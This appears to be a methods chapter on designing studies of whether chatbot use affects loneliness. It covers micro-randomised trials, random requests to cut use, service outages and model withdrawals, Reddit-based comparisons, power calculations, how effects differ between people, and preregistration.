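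A trial in which people start using a chatbot is more useful to a school deciding whether to give pupils one, while a trial in which people stop is more useful to an adult who has used one for two years and is considering a break. The example study follows existing users, so a trial of stopping or cutting down suits it better. Zhao and colleagues note that this may also become the only practical kind of trial, because fewer and fewer people have never used AI.

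## Using random requests and service interruptions

A trial of giving up chatbots leaves out people who refuse to stop, and it randomises each person only once. A gentler method is to ask people to change their habits on randomly chosen days. In the example study, the app could ask each participant, on a random half of afternoons, to use the chatbot less that evening. Participants would be free to ignore the request. The researchers would compare each person's evenings after a request with their other evenings.

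A study that uses random requests has an encouragement design. Around 1970, researchers evaluated the children's programme *Sesame Street* by encouraging a random group of families to let their children watch it. In *Experiments in the Wild*, Schmiedek and Neubauer (2020) applied the idea within one person's life, where the encouragement comes on random occasions instead of going to a random group of people.

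A micro-randomised trial also randomises each person many times. Klasnja and colleagues proposed the design in 2015 for testing health apps. Their later trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, randomised the app's action at five points a day for 42 days, or up to 210 times per person, according to the review *Evaluation Methods Applied to Digital Health Interventions*. The outcome was the number of steps taken in the 30 minutes after each randomisation. Schmiedek and Neubauer's design adds a further outcome, such as mood, that the changed behaviour might affect.

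A micro-randomised trial of chatbot use would estimate

effect of a request = average over all occasions of (next rating if the app sends a request now − next rating if it does not)

Chance decides which of the two happens, so occasions with and without a request are alike on average.

The chance of a request can vary from one occasion to the next as long as researchers know what it was each time, as Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016) show in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*. Researchers might not want to discourage a very lonely person from using the chatbot, so they could send a request on 20% of occasions when someone has just reported being very lonely and on 50% of other occasions. Suppose people are very lonely on a fifth of occasions, their next loneliness rating is 70 after those occasions and 30 after others, and requests have no effect. Ratings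 would average 33.6 after a request and 41.4 otherwise, only because requests mostly arrive at less lonely times. Because researchers set the probabilities, they can weight each rating by the inverse of the probability of what happened, whether a request was sent or not, as in a marginal structural model. Both averages are then 38.

The effect also depends on the schedule, since people may ignore their fifth request in a week. Boruvka and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the effect together with how often people received requests.

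### Checking requests against the log

Requests can be used to estimate the effect of a behaviour only if they change that behaviour. *Causal effects of sedentary breaks on affective and cognitive parameters* (Giurgiu, Timm and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to use Schmiedek and Neubauer's design. For 15 working days, 211 university employees wore a sensor on one thigh. After they had sat for 30 minutes, their phones showed either a request to take a three-minute break or a neutral notice that a questionnaire was coming. The sensor recorded 4.4 minutes of sitting in the five minutes after a neutral notice, and 2.5 minutes less after a request. The researchers estimated that a three-minute break improved people's mood by about one point out of 100 and their energy by 2.4 points.

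A chatbot study can use the log in place of a sensor. People who have just been asked to use the chatbot less may say that they did, but the log records how many minutes they used it. It also shows whether they cut back on personal conversations or only on questions about spreadsheets, and whether they just postponed a conversation until midnight. However, the log overstates the reduction if people switch to another company's chatbot. If logged use falls by ten minutes but five of those minutes go to another service, the estimated effect of each minute will be half its true size.

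The requests also reveal to participants that the study is about chatbots, so asking for logs only at the end protects less against the observer effect.

No published study seems to have used random requests to vary ordinary chatbot use and then measured loneliness. A 2025 protocol, *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention*, describes a planned 12-week micro-randomised trial in the mental health app Wysa, but the trial would vary the support offered to people with chronic pain, not how much they use the app.

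### From a request to ten minutes of use

Suppose half of a person's evenings are ordinary and half are bad, perhaps because of an argument. On bad evenings the person is lonelier and chats more. A request cuts use by ten minutes on either kind of evening, and each minute of chatting raises loneliness by 0.05 points.

| | Ordinary evening | Bad evening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 20 min, loneliness 30 | 60 min, loneliness 50 | 40 min, loneliness 40 |
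| Request | 10 min, loneliness 29.5 | 50 min, loneliness 49.5 | 30 min, loneliness 39.5 |

On evenings without a request, 40 extra minutes go with 20 extra points, so ten minutes of chatting would appear to add 5 points of loneliness. Requests are equally common on ordinary and bad evenings, so the averages give the right answer:

effect of one minute = change in loneliness / change in minutes = −0.5 / −10 = 0.05

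That is 0.5 points for every ten minutes. The same division is used for minutes of use in a deactivation trial. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents encouragement designs as the experimental counterpart of what economists call instrumental variables.

Random errors in logged minutes also matter less with this method. They can halve an ordinary within-person slope, but they average out when evenings with requests are compared with evenings without them, so the estimated cut in use is still about ten minutes. Systematic errors, such as a session rule that misses half of everyone's minutes, still bias the estimate.

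The estimate covers only the occasions on which a request changes what people do. If someone would talk to the chatbot at eleven at night regardless of the request, the estimate excludes the effect of that conversation, although it may be the most relevant one for dependence. Researchers also can't detect slow effects, such as losing touch with friends, by cutting ten minutes of chatbot use from a single evening.

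### When a request does more than cut use

The calculation assumes that a request affects loneliness only by changing chatbot use. A request to call a friend before opening the chatbot violates this assumption because the call itself can reduce loneliness. For example, if the request cuts use by ten minutes, the shorter chats might lower average loneliness by 0.5 points. If it also leads to a call on 30% of evenings, and each call lowers loneliness by 5 points, the calls lower the average by another 1.5. Dividing the total drop of 2 points by ten minutes gives four times the true effect of chatting. If chatting had no effect, it would still appear to add 1.5 points of loneliness per ten minutes.

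But if someone received only a request to chat less and then phoned a friend because the evening was free, that call would be part of the effect of using the chatbot less. This is because the example study compares chatting with whatever the person would otherwise have done.

Asking people to call a friend may still be more useful in practice. An app designer may only want to know whether the request makes people less lonely, and the 2-point drop measures that effect without any division. The example study could randomly assign participants each day to no request, a request to chat less or a request to call a friend first. If both requests cut use equally, the 1.5-point difference between them is the effect of the extra calls. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) covers trials with several options like these, for yes-or-no outcomes such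 as whether a person felt lonely.

Even a plain request to chat less may affect people directly, for example by reminding them that they are alone. Sending a neutral notice on the other days, as Giurgiu and colleagues did, controls for the effect of hearing from the app. Researchers can also use earlier logs to find participants who never chat in the evening. A request can't reduce these people's evening use, so if it changes their loneliness, it must do so in some other way.

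When a request barely changes chatbot use, any direct effect it has on loneliness causes a larger error in the estimated effect of use. If the request directly raises loneliness by 0.2 points, the error is 0.2 points per ten minutes of use when the request cuts use by ten minutes, but 1 point per ten minutes when it cuts use by two. Weak requests also magnify chance error. With one rating per evening and compliance of 79%, the example study would have about 6,600 evening ratings. If each person's ratings vary from evening to evening with a standard deviation of 15 points, the estimated effect of a request on loneliness would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points.

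| Cut in use | Effect of the request on loneliness | Effect of ten minutes' use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 | 0.5 ± 0.7 |
| 2 minutes | −0.1 ± 0.7 | 0.5 ± 3.6 |

Even with the stronger request, the researchers would be unable to rule out an effect of zero. The weaker request is worse than it looks in the table, because the cut in use is also an estimate, and dividing by a number that could be close to zero can give almost any result. Schmiedek and Neubauer simulated studies of this kind. In their worst case, with 20 people, 20 occasions each, very weak requests and a model that ignored differences between people, the average error was −293%, which means that the estimated effect had, on average, the wrong sign and nearly twice its true size.

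The method also assumes that nobody responds to a request by doing the opposite. Suppose a request cuts use by 30 minutes on 40% of evenings, but on another 10% it irritates people into chatting for 20 minutes more. Average use still falls by 10 minutes. If 10 minutes of chatting adds 0.5 points of loneliness on the first kind of evening and 1.5 on the second, the request lowers average loneliness by only 0.3 points. The estimated effect is therefore 0.3 points per 10 minutes, which is lower than the true effect on either kind of evening. Researchers can check the logs for signs of this, such as more evenings of very heavy use after requests than without them.

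If chance decides separately each day whether to send a request, a simple spillover into the next day cancels out, because yesterday's request is equally common on days with and without one today. It does not cancel if researchers spare participants by never sending requests two days in a row. At the extreme, with requests every other day, each day without a request follows a day with one. If people who normally chat for 40 minutes a day postpone ten of them until the next day, use will be 30 minutes on request days and 50 on the others, and the cut will look like 20 minutes instead of ten. Under any schedule, postponed conversations also mean that a request reduces total use by less than the drop in the same evening's log.

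### Outages and bans

Companies and governments sometimes interrupt a chatbot service for everyone. An outage is the interruption most like a random request, because users don't choose it and rarely expect it. Services may fail more often when they are busy, so researchers should compare an outage with the same hour and weekday in other weeks. They should also compare the affected users with people who use another company's chatbot, because a storm or a big football match that evening would affect both groups.

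*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) lists 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026, which researchers could use to determine when service was interrupted. For 17 makers of AI models, it includes 709 disruptions relevant to software developers that lasted between an hour and a day, averaging about 3.6 hours. At that rate, a provider would have about two such disruptions in 28 days, though some may have left the chatbot working. Prompts in the example study are nearly three hours apart, so most participants would receive only one or two during an outage.

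Outages can also affect mood for reasons other than a missed conversation. A student who loses help with an essay due at midnight will be upset about the essay. This breaks the same assumption as the request to call a friend, but researchers could reduce the problem by using earlier logs to identify people who mostly chat about personal matters and analysing them separately.

No published study seems to have used a chatbot outage to measure loneliness or mood. Wu used an eight-hour disruption to study automated cryptocurrency trading. That day, about a third fewer accounts released new trading programs on the Ethereum network, while programs already running kept trading. The other outage studies that Wu cites are about finance and work. Research on dependence has missed an opportunity here, because an outage leaves people who would not volunteer for a deactivation trial without the chatbot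 for a few hours.

A ban lasts longer than an outage but gives people more time to get round it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT and found a large but brief fall in output. It attributes the quick recovery to people getting round the block, and examines their use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. It did not study well-being. A ban that people couldn't avoid would show what happens when someone's friends lose their chatbots too, which trials of unconnected individuals can't. However, a ban in one country is a single case, and anything else that happened there in the same weeks could explain the result.

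### When a companion changes

Removing a feature or replacing a model leaves the chatbot available but changes how it behaves. In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors, the maker of Replika removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. When users flirted, their companions now replied with requests to change the subject instead of flirting back.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, and their share of all posts rose by 11 percentage points. That share fell by one point over the same dates in 2022 and by four points after a different Replika update in June 2023, so seasonal changes or routine complaints about updates are unlikely to explain the rise.

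But the total number of posts also quadrupled, from about 93 to 374 a day, so different people may have been posting. If the usual 93 posts a day had stayed as negative as before, the rise would have occurred even if only 42% of the additional 281 were negative. Some of the new posters may have been unhappy for years and now had a reason to post. The study is good evidence that the change upset many users, but weak evidence of how much the average user's mood fell.

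A later version of this research, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, added OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that it covered 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on ChatGPT forums. The counts in the earlier version imply a rise from about 25% to 38% for Replika, so the size of the increase seems to depend on which posts the researchers included or how they classified them. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% of the Replika posts and about 15% of the ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health. De Freitas noted that these are measures of language, not clinical assessments, and that Reddit posters are not typical users.

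Other accounts of GPT-4o's withdrawal are even more selective. The Decoder describes a study by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University, who analysed 1,482 posts from a campaign to keep the model and found that users grieved for it as they would for a dead friend. Everyone in the campaign objected to the change, so the posts can't show how common such grief was. OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o and later announced that it would withdraw the model permanently on 13 February 2026. In *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, Semafor interviewed four people with AI companions about the permanent withdrawal. None of these studies and reports used momentary self-reports.

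These events can't stand in for an ordinary day without a chatbot, because after a day off the companion is still there and behaves as before. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examined online communities and found that people's reactions to losing a companion depended partly on how final the loss seemed and how human they considered the companion. De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things they valued had ceased to exist. On a scale from 0 to 100, the users rated how much they would mourn Replika at 64, a pet at 75 and a favourite brand at 47. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app as at losing Replika, but to mourn Replika more. These participants came from Replika's official online communities, so they were probably more attached than most users.

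Dividing the change in loneliness by the change in minutes would therefore be a mistake. Suppose an update makes a companion colder, and people chat for ten minutes less and become 4 points lonelier because they miss its old personality. Dividing would give a 4-point drop in loneliness for every ten minutes of chatting, even if chatting had never helped. Researchers can instead use a change of model to see how vulnerable people are to losing a particular companion, which is close to one part of dependence.

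Advance notice of a service change complicates before-and-after comparisons. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that some users were already building their own versions before GPT-4o's final withdrawal. If people start worrying when the company announces a change, their worry ratings from the week before it takes effect are too high to serve as a baseline.

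### Replika users compared with other people on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit posts to study what happens after people start using an AI companion. They identified 3,451 people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after their first post on a Replika forum. One comparison group posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, another about voice assistants such as Alexa, and a third on general forums but not about AI.

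The researchers matched these groups by propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with a given history belongs to the Replika group. The score used people's activity on Reddit, the words they used and earlier signs of loneliness, depression and other problems. After sorting people with similar scores into narrow bands and dropping bands with too few people, the researchers kept 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group. They then calculated a difference-in-differences:

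effect = change among Replika users − change among similar people in the comparison group

This calculation removes stable differences between the groups, but it assumes that both would have changed equally without Replika.

Classifiers trained on Reddit posts estimated how often people expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. All three became more common among Replika users relative to every comparison group. The increase was 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points for loneliness and 0.6 to 1.4 for suicidal thoughts. Replika users also wrote more about other people.

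However, the loneliness result seems to come from declines in the comparison groups rather than from Replika users becoming lonelier. In the published table, Replika users' lonely language barely changed (0.03), while it fell in all three comparison groups (−0.30 to −0.47). Matching could produce this pattern without any effect of Replika, in the same way that cross-lagged panel models produce false effects. The comparison members who resembled Replika users may have been going through an unusually lonely period and then recovered.

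Another weakness is that the starting date is a person's first post about Replika, not their first use of it. People may start posting because something has gone wrong. Yuan and colleagues selected users from posts written between January 2023 and February 2025. That period includes the removal of erotic role-play, when posting on Replika forums quadrupled. For some people, the year "after Replika" may be the year after they lost the companion they knew. Chat logs would show when each person first used Replika.

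Yuan and colleagues argue that randomly assigning people to use a companion chatbot would be neither practical nor ethical. Guingrich and Graziano have since shown that it is practical, at least for three weeks with volunteers. Random requests require even less of participants.

A study that is already collecting momentary self-reports when a model changes would have better evidence than Reddit posts, because the same people would rate their loneliness before and after the change, whether or not they wanted to complain. If loneliness rose from 40 to 46 among users of the changed chatbot and from 40 to 42 among users of another company's, the estimated effect of the change would be 4 points. Researchers can't schedule an outage, but they can recruit users of both services and watch for announced withdrawals. To get a clean baseline, they would need to start collecting ratings before the announcement,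 so a study that runs for several months has a better chance of getting one than a 28-day study.

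## How many people are needed, and whose effects the average hides

The example study would collect about 33,000 loneliness ratings, but many of them would not help to estimate the effect of chatting. A person's ratings help only if their chatbot use varies, and many people chat too rarely for that. Even a precise estimate of the average effect can hide strong effects on some people, in either direction.

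### What determines the precision

A within-person analysis in effect estimates a slope for each person, such as the change in loneliness per ten minutes of chatting, and then averages the slopes. One person's slope has an error variance of *s*²/(*T* × *v*). Here *s*² is the variance in the person's ratings that the model leaves unexplained, *T* is the number of prompts they answer and *v* is the variance of their chatbot use around their own average. People's true slopes also differ, with a standard deviation of *t*. Averaging over *N* people divides both variances by *N*:

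variance of the average effect = *t*²/*N* + *s*²/(*N* × *T* × *v*)

The square root is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The formula is approximate because it assumes that everyone answers the same number of prompts and varies their chatbot use by the same amount, and that the leftover errors at different prompts are unrelated.

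LaHuis, Jenkins and colleagues (2020) set out a general version in *The Effects of Misspecifying the Random Part of Multilevel Models*. They also simulated what happens when a model wrongly gives everyone the same slope, which amounts to leaving out *t*. Where slopes differed most, the standard errors were about a third too small. Allowing slopes to differ when they were really the same had almost no effect, so researchers lose little by always letting them differ.

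In the example study, *N* is 300 and *T* is about 110, because participants miss about a fifth of the 140 prompts. It is convenient to count 15 points of loneliness, the usual variation in one person's ratings, as one unit, so that *s* = 1. Ten minutes of conversation is one unit of use. Suppose *t* = 0.10, so the effect of ten minutes varies between people with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If a person's minutes vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of ten, then *v* = 1 and

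standard error = √(0.01/300 + 1/33,000) = 0.008

or 0.12 points of loneliness. By the power formula in Yang, Steingrimsson and Schmid (2021), *Sample size calculations for n-of-1 trials*, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. Here that is about a third of a point.

### Most people chat too rarely

Most people's use varies less than that. The 425 weekly ChatGPT users who gave Sehgal and colleagues their research records had a median of 0.25 conversations a day, or seven in 28 days. If each conversation lasts ten minutes and falls in a different gap between prompts, 7 of the 140 prompts, or 5%, follow a chat. The variance is then 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, and the standard error rises to 0.026.

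| Chatbot use | Prompts that follow a chat | Standard error | Effect the study would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes vary freely (*v* = 1) | Not applicable | 0.12 points | 0.3 points |
| One chat a day | 20% | 0.22 points | 0.6 points |
| Seven chats in 28 days | 5% | 0.39 points | 1.1 points |
| Seven chats, one in five of them personal | 1% | 0.83 points | 2.3 points |

The last row may be the most realistic, because the example study asks about personal conversations. But the median covers only ChatGPT and includes earlier months, when people may have used it less. In the related study of depression symptoms, people who had used ChatGPT in the previous two weeks had a median of seven conversations in that time, twice the rate assumed here.

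Recruiting frequent users improves precision most. Three hundred people who chat once a day give as precise an estimate as about 900 who chat seven times a month, although the result then applies only to frequent users. In a survey of 500 Prolific workers by Sehgal and colleagues, 32% said they used ChatGPT at least daily, but frequent users are hard to identify because people estimate their use badly and asking for a log at the start would reveal what the study is about. Very frequent use can also reduce precision, which is highest when half of a person's self-report prompts follow a chat, and someone who chats before every prompt provides no comparison.

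When people rarely use the chatbot, running the study for longer lowers the standard error nearly as much as recruiting more people. For people with seven chats a month, doubling the length to 56 days lowers it from 0.39 to 0.28 points, and doubling the number of people lowers it to 0.27. If use varied freely, the extra weeks would help much less, because more ratings don't reduce *t*²/*N*.

The app could also send extra prompts soon after conversations, each paired with a prompt at the same time on a day without a chat. Half of these prompts would follow a chat, so each would provide about as much information as five random ones. Seven pairs would add as much information as two more weeks of the ordinary schedule. To time these prompts, the app would have to monitor chatbot use as it happened.

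Researchers should expect to lose data under any design. *Impact of a Momentary Mindfulness Intervention* describes a study that aimed for 150 people with 80 occasions each and ended with 91 people and about 63 occasions each, less than half of the planned ratings. A pilot makes the plan more realistic. For *Parent–adolescent interaction quality and adolescent affect*, researchers used data from 49 adolescents to simulate the main study, which was planned for 120 people with 20 observations each and obtained 95% of that total. Murayama, Usami and Sakaki offer a web app for power calculations with models of this kind. A chatbot pilot should above all measure *v*, the number researchers are most likely to guess wrongly.

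### Effects that differ from person to person

An average effect of zero could mean that chatting affects nobody, or that it makes some people less lonely and others lonelier. If effects follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation (*t*) of 0.10, about 16% of people have an effect above 0.10, which means ten minutes of chatting makes them at least 1.5 points lonelier. About another 16% become at least 1.5 points less lonely.

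Social media researchers have argued about such differences for several years. Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) examined them in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* by asking 63 teenagers six times a day for a week how happy they felt and how they had used social media in the past hour. On average, happiness had no clear link with passive use, such as looking at other people's posts. When the researchers estimated the link for each teenager, they reported that 46% felt better after passive use, 10% felt worse and 44% felt no different.

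Each of these estimates is based on only about 34 answers. In *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research*, Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski (2025) reanalysed the data and calculated an interval for each person. Only one of the 63 intervals lay entirely beyond 0.14 points on the seven-point happiness scale. The other 62 results were inconclusive, so they don't show that social media had no effect on those teenagers.

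The example study would have the same problem. The table below shows how many people would appear to have an effect of more than 1.5 points in either direction if 32% actually do.

| | Chats before 5% of prompts | Chats before 20% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 32% | 32% |
| Each person estimated separately | 82% | 70% |
| Estimates from a multilevel model | about 0% | 1% |

Estimating each person's effect separately exaggerates the differences between people, because noise spreads the estimates out. For people who chat before 5% of prompts, the standard error is 6.6 points, so about 82% of them would appear to be affected even if chatting affected nobody. A multilevel model, like the one Beyens and colleagues used, pulls each estimate towards the average. This gives a better estimate for each person but makes people look more alike than they are.

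The only real way to make individual estimates more precise is to collect more ratings from each person. *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology* (2024) notes that the number of measurements per person greatly affects how accurately researchers can estimate an individual's effect. Someone who chats before 20% of prompts would need to answer about 625 prompts, over more than five months, to reduce the standard error of their own estimate to 1.5 points. Yang and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing a sample size for the average effect first, then checking whether individual estimates would be precise enough to be useful.

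Researchers can still estimate how widely effects vary in the population without knowing who has which effect. They take the average and the spread, *t*, from the model and calculate what share of a bell curve lies beyond a given effect size. When Vuorre and colleagues did this with the teenagers' data, the average was 0.17 and the spread 0.42, which put 23% of teenagers below −0.14, 24% near zero and 53% above 0.14. The negative group was larger than the original 10%, though its interval ran from 8% to 39% and the cut-offs differed slightly. The noise therefore casts much more doubt on the labels given to individual teenagers than on the idea that effects differ.

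Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024), in *How should we investigate variation*, recommend reporting a heterogeneity interval. This is the average effect plus or minus 1.96 × *t*, and it should contain 95% of people's effects. In the example study, with an average effect of zero, the interval would run from about −3 to +3 points per ten minutes. Researchers also need to report the uncertainty in *t*, which can be large.

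Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers (2024) reply in *Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects* by citing a larger study, in which 387 adolescents received 126 prompts over three weeks. Browsing social media had no effect on well-being on average, but 20% of the adolescents had a negative estimate beyond the cut-off and 20% had a positive one. Only 5% had a statistically significant negative effect and 3% a significant positive one. If each adolescent's effect were estimated separately, chance alone would produce 2.5% in each direction, which is not far below these figures. Valkenburg and colleagues argue that harm to even 5% of young people would affect nearly four million in the United States. These data are weak evidence that harm is that common, though it would matter if it were.

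If individual effects are lasting traits, they should reappear when researchers measure the same people again. In *Changing or stable?*, Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024) measured 297 adolescents from the same project again after six months. The adolescents' usual levels of well-being correlated at 0.73 between the two periods, but the estimated effects of social media on their well-being correlated at only 0.11. Noise must explain some of the low correlation, because a rough calculation with *t* = 0.10 suggests that even perfectly stable effects would have correlated at only about 0.45, given how many prompts people answered. The rest could be due to real change, the Covid-19 lockdown between the two periods or a change in how the questionnaire asked about use. Pouwels and colleagues warn against basing help for particular teenagers on one three-week study.

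*Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (2026), the newest study in this line of research, reports far more harm. Its 479 adolescents kept daily diaries for 100 days, and social media had consistently negative effects across well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends for 60% of them. The difference may come from the daily lag or from the platforms, since TikTok, YouTube and Instagram had negative links while WhatsApp and Snapchat did not. But when a model pulls noisy estimates towards a slightly negative average, most of them will be negative too, so a majority of negative estimates does not establish that social media harm a majority of teenagers.

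The link between chatting and mood can also vary from person to person even when chatting affects everyone the same way. If Ana chats mostly on free evenings and Ben mostly after arguments, chatting will seem to help Ana and harm Ben even if it does nothing to either. Asking people to chat less at random times avoids this, because chance decides when each person cuts down. Researchers can also choose in advance a few characteristics likely to explain differences in the effect, such as living alone, and test whether the average effect differs between people with and without them. That requires far fewer ratings per person than estimating every individual's effect.

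### Which effects are large enough to matter

Before they can run equivalence tests, researchers need to choose a smallest effect of interest, below which they would treat an effect as too small to matter. The two sides of the social media debate have used very different values:

| Source | Smallest effect of interest | Equivalent in the example study |
|---|---|---|
| Valkenburg and colleagues | 0.05 standard deviations | 0.75 points |
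| Vuorre and colleagues | 0.14 points on a seven-point scale | 2 points |
| Johannes and colleagues | 1 point on a seven-point scale | 14 points |

Johannes and colleagues deliberately chose a large value to illustrate the method. By that standard, almost nobody in the 2020 data had an important link between passive Instagram use and happiness. (They report 0.00007%, but their figures imply a proportion of 0.00007, which is 0.007%.) Vuorre and colleagues' value has the clearest rationale, because it is roughly the smallest change that people notice on scales of this type. Two points per ten minutes is therefore a reasonable choice for the example study.

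An effect that people notice can still be unimportant over a month. If each of seven conversations in a month makes someone 2 points lonelier for two hours, their average loneliness over that month's waking hours rises by only 0.07 points. The total harm would be greater if the conversations also had harmful effects that lasted longer than two hours.

### Small effects that build up or fade

Suppose a daily conversation leaves someone 0.2 points lonelier the next morning, which is too little for the example study to detect reliably. The total after *n* days depends on *f*, the share of the effect that remains from one day to the next:

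total = 0.2 × (1 − *f*ⁿ) / (1 − *f*)

| Share remaining each day | Total after 28 days | Total after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 90% | 1.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 99% | 4.9 points | 19.5 points |

The same momentary effect can be negligible if it fades or serious if it adds up. People who disagree about whether small effects matter tend to make different assumptions about which will happen. A four-week study can do little to settle the question, because it is hard to tell whether 90% or 99% of an effect carries over from one day to the next.

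The formula also assumes that people do nothing about their loneliness. Pouwels and colleagues describe two kinds of feedback in social media use that could also occur with chatbots. Heavy use might isolate someone, who then goes online more to find company, making the harm worse. Or the person might notice that they feel worse and start seeing friends again, which would reduce the harm. Marciano and colleagues called the link between smartphones and adolescents' well-being "ephemeral", but chatbots may work differently. To measure how effects build up in chatbot users, researchers need trials that last for months, or repeated weeks of prompts over a year.

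### Rare and severe harm

Some of the most serious harms feared from chatbots, such as a delusion that a chatbot encourages or a suicide attempt, would affect few users. Suppose chatbots cause such a crisis in one user in 1,000 each year. Among 300 people followed for 28 days, researchers would expect 0.02 cases, so they would almost certainly see none. That result would rule out only a four-week risk above about 1%. The people at greatest risk may also be the least likely to volunteer or to keep answering prompts.

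Effects that don't follow a bell curve could also produce an average of zero with *t* = 0.10. For example, ten minutes of chatting might make 2% of people 10.5 points lonelier and everyone else 0.2 points less lonely. The example study would include about six of the badly affected people, but the estimates from a model that assumes a bell curve would be mild in both directions.

Research on rare harms has to start from the people who came to harm. In a case-control study, researchers compare people who had a crisis with similar people who did not, and check whether their earlier chatbot use differed. Following users until 200 had a crisis would take 200,000 person-years at the rate above, whereas hospitals could identify such patients directly. Researchers could also compare a patient's chat log from the days before the crisis with the same person's log from ordinary weeks, although a developing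 illness could itself increase chatbot use. Case reports, such as the 185 in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, can suggest how harm happens but not how often, because they don't include unharmed users.

### What to decide before seeing the results

Researchers can preregister a study by publishing their plan, with a date, before they see the results. Beyens and colleagues did so before collecting any data. In a chatbot study, the logs may exist before the study begins, so the important deadline is the moment when anyone links them to the ratings. Until then, researchers can examine the logs alone to check how often people chat. The example study's plan could be:

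| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Main outcome | Loneliness right now, from 0 to 100 |
| Measure of use | Minutes of personal conversation, with a 30-minute session rule, counting only messages sent before the person starts the questionnaire |
| Lag | Use since the previous prompt on the same day |
| Exclusions | The first two days, and ratings that a chatbot supplied; no minimum compliance |
| Smallest effect of interest | 2 points per ten minutes |

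The plan should also name the statistical model and a fallback. Pouwels and colleagues planned to analyse three outcomes together, but that model did not produce a stable solution. Their plan already said how to simplify it, so they did not have to improvise after seeing the data. Researchers can show how other defensible analysis choices affect the results in a specification curve. Johannes and colleagues suggest that researchers who can't agree on one smallest effect of interest show the results for a range of values.

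Finally, the plan should state which results would count against the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that ten minutes of personal conversation makes people at least 2 points lonelier by the next prompt. An estimate of 0.9 points with a standard error of 0.39 has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 1.7. The whole interval lies below 2 points, so this result counts against the hypothesis, even though it is statistically significant and many papers would report it as support. An interval from 2.3 to 3.8 would support the predicted link, though confounders could still have produced it. An interval from 0.5 to 3.5 would leave the question open, and the researchers would need more people, more weeks or participants who chat more often.
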